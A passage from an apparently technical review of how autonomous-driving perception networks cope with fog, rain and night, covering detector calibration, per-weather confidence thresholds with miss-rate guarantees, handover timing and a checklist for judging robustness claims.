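where $N$ is the total number of detections. In the tests by Mahin and colleagues, DETR's error rose from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night, so its confidence became an even worse guide. YOLO11m's error fell slightly, from 0.021 to 0.014, while its detection score dropped by more than half.

YOLO11m can have a low calibration error because ECE counts only the detections a network makes. If a detector reports 30 of 100 objects with 90% confidence and 27 are correct, its calibration error is zero, but it has missed 73 objects. A lane detector that returns nothing in fog gives no confidence score to check, so a monitor should treat missing lanes as a warning. For steering networks like DAVE-2, which output no confidence score, the monitor could measure how much several separately trained networks disagree,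 although they may all make the same mistake.

### A different threshold for each kind of weather

An object detector reports only detections whose confidence exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more objects but causes more false alarms. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) tested whether setting a separate threshold for each kind of weather can limit how many objects the detector YOLOv8x misses, without retraining it. They allowed it to miss 20% of objects on average.

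For each condition, they took $n$ labelled images and chose the highest threshold that satisfied

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R} + \frac{1}{n+1} \le 0.20,$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the average share of objects missed. The extra terms provide a safety margin for small samples. With 128 foggy images, the detector may miss at most 19.4% of objects on those images, and with 20 images at most 16%.

| Test images | Threshold | Objects missed | False alarms per image |
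|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | One for all weather | 25.1% | not given |
| Fog, rain, snow and sand | One for each condition | 18.8–19.4% | 1.6–6.2 |
| Night | Set on clear days | 28–36% | not given |
| Night | One for each condition | within 20% | 43–117 |

Separate thresholds kept misses within the limit, but at night they produced up to 117 false alarms per image, far too many for a car to brake for each one. Lowering the threshold can't recover every missed object, because the detector missed 11–18% of objects at every usable threshold.

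The method also needs the current weather as an input, but the camera-based weather estimators Taylor and colleagues tried could not reliably identify fog. The guarantee applies only on average, over new images like those used to set the threshold. If the threshold was set using images of light fog, the guarantee doesn't hold in dense fog.

They also propose a rule that needs no weather label. It estimates the probability that each detection is real and keeps those with a probability of at least 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. With λ = 10, the cut-off is 9.1%. But in fog, about 17% of the detections near this cut-off were real, so the estimates were too low and the rule discarded some detections it should have kept. The rule doesn't yet guarantee a maximum miss rate in each condition.

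For a lane detector, a lower threshold could recover faint markings but might also turn tyre marks into lanes.

Pasandideh and Rettberg propose a table of precomputed fault results for their small robot, but using it also depends on the robot recognising the condition. If the robot mistakes the worst fog in their data for the mildest, it retrieves a within-tolerance accuracy of 44.5% instead of 31.0%. Even a correct match gives only an average for that fault, and the error on the current frame may be much larger.

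### Handing control back in time

The vehicle has to request a handover before conditions reach the system's limit. Suppose fog thickens so that visibility falls by half a metre for every metre driven. A driver who needs ten seconds to take over at 30 m/s covers 300 metres in that time, and visibility falls by 150 metres. A system that needs at least 150 metres of visibility therefore has to request the handover while visibility is still 300 metres.

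A sudden fog bank gives no warning, so the network has to keep the lane for a while outside its operational design domain. If the driver doesn't respond to a transition demand, Regulation 157 requires the system to perform a minimum risk manoeuvre, which can mean stopping the car. The car still has to stay in its lane during the manoeuvre. Tests should therefore include several seconds of driving in conditions worse than that domain allows, with and without a response from the driver.

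### A checklist for reading a robustness claim

- Which conditions does the claim cover, in metres of visibility, millimetres of rain or other measurable units?
- Did the network train on the same degradation, or on near-copies of the test images?
- Is there a matched clean control, which the JetBot study lacked?
- Does the claim include the score at each severity level, and the worst condition beside the average?
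- How many independent drives or runs support it, and is the lower end of the uncertainty range above a pass mark fixed in advance?
- Did the network drive a vehicle, or only process recorded images? Was any of the weather real?
- Are the tested weights the ones that will go into the vehicle?
- How does the vehicle recognise that it has left its domain, how often does it fail to, and what does it do next?
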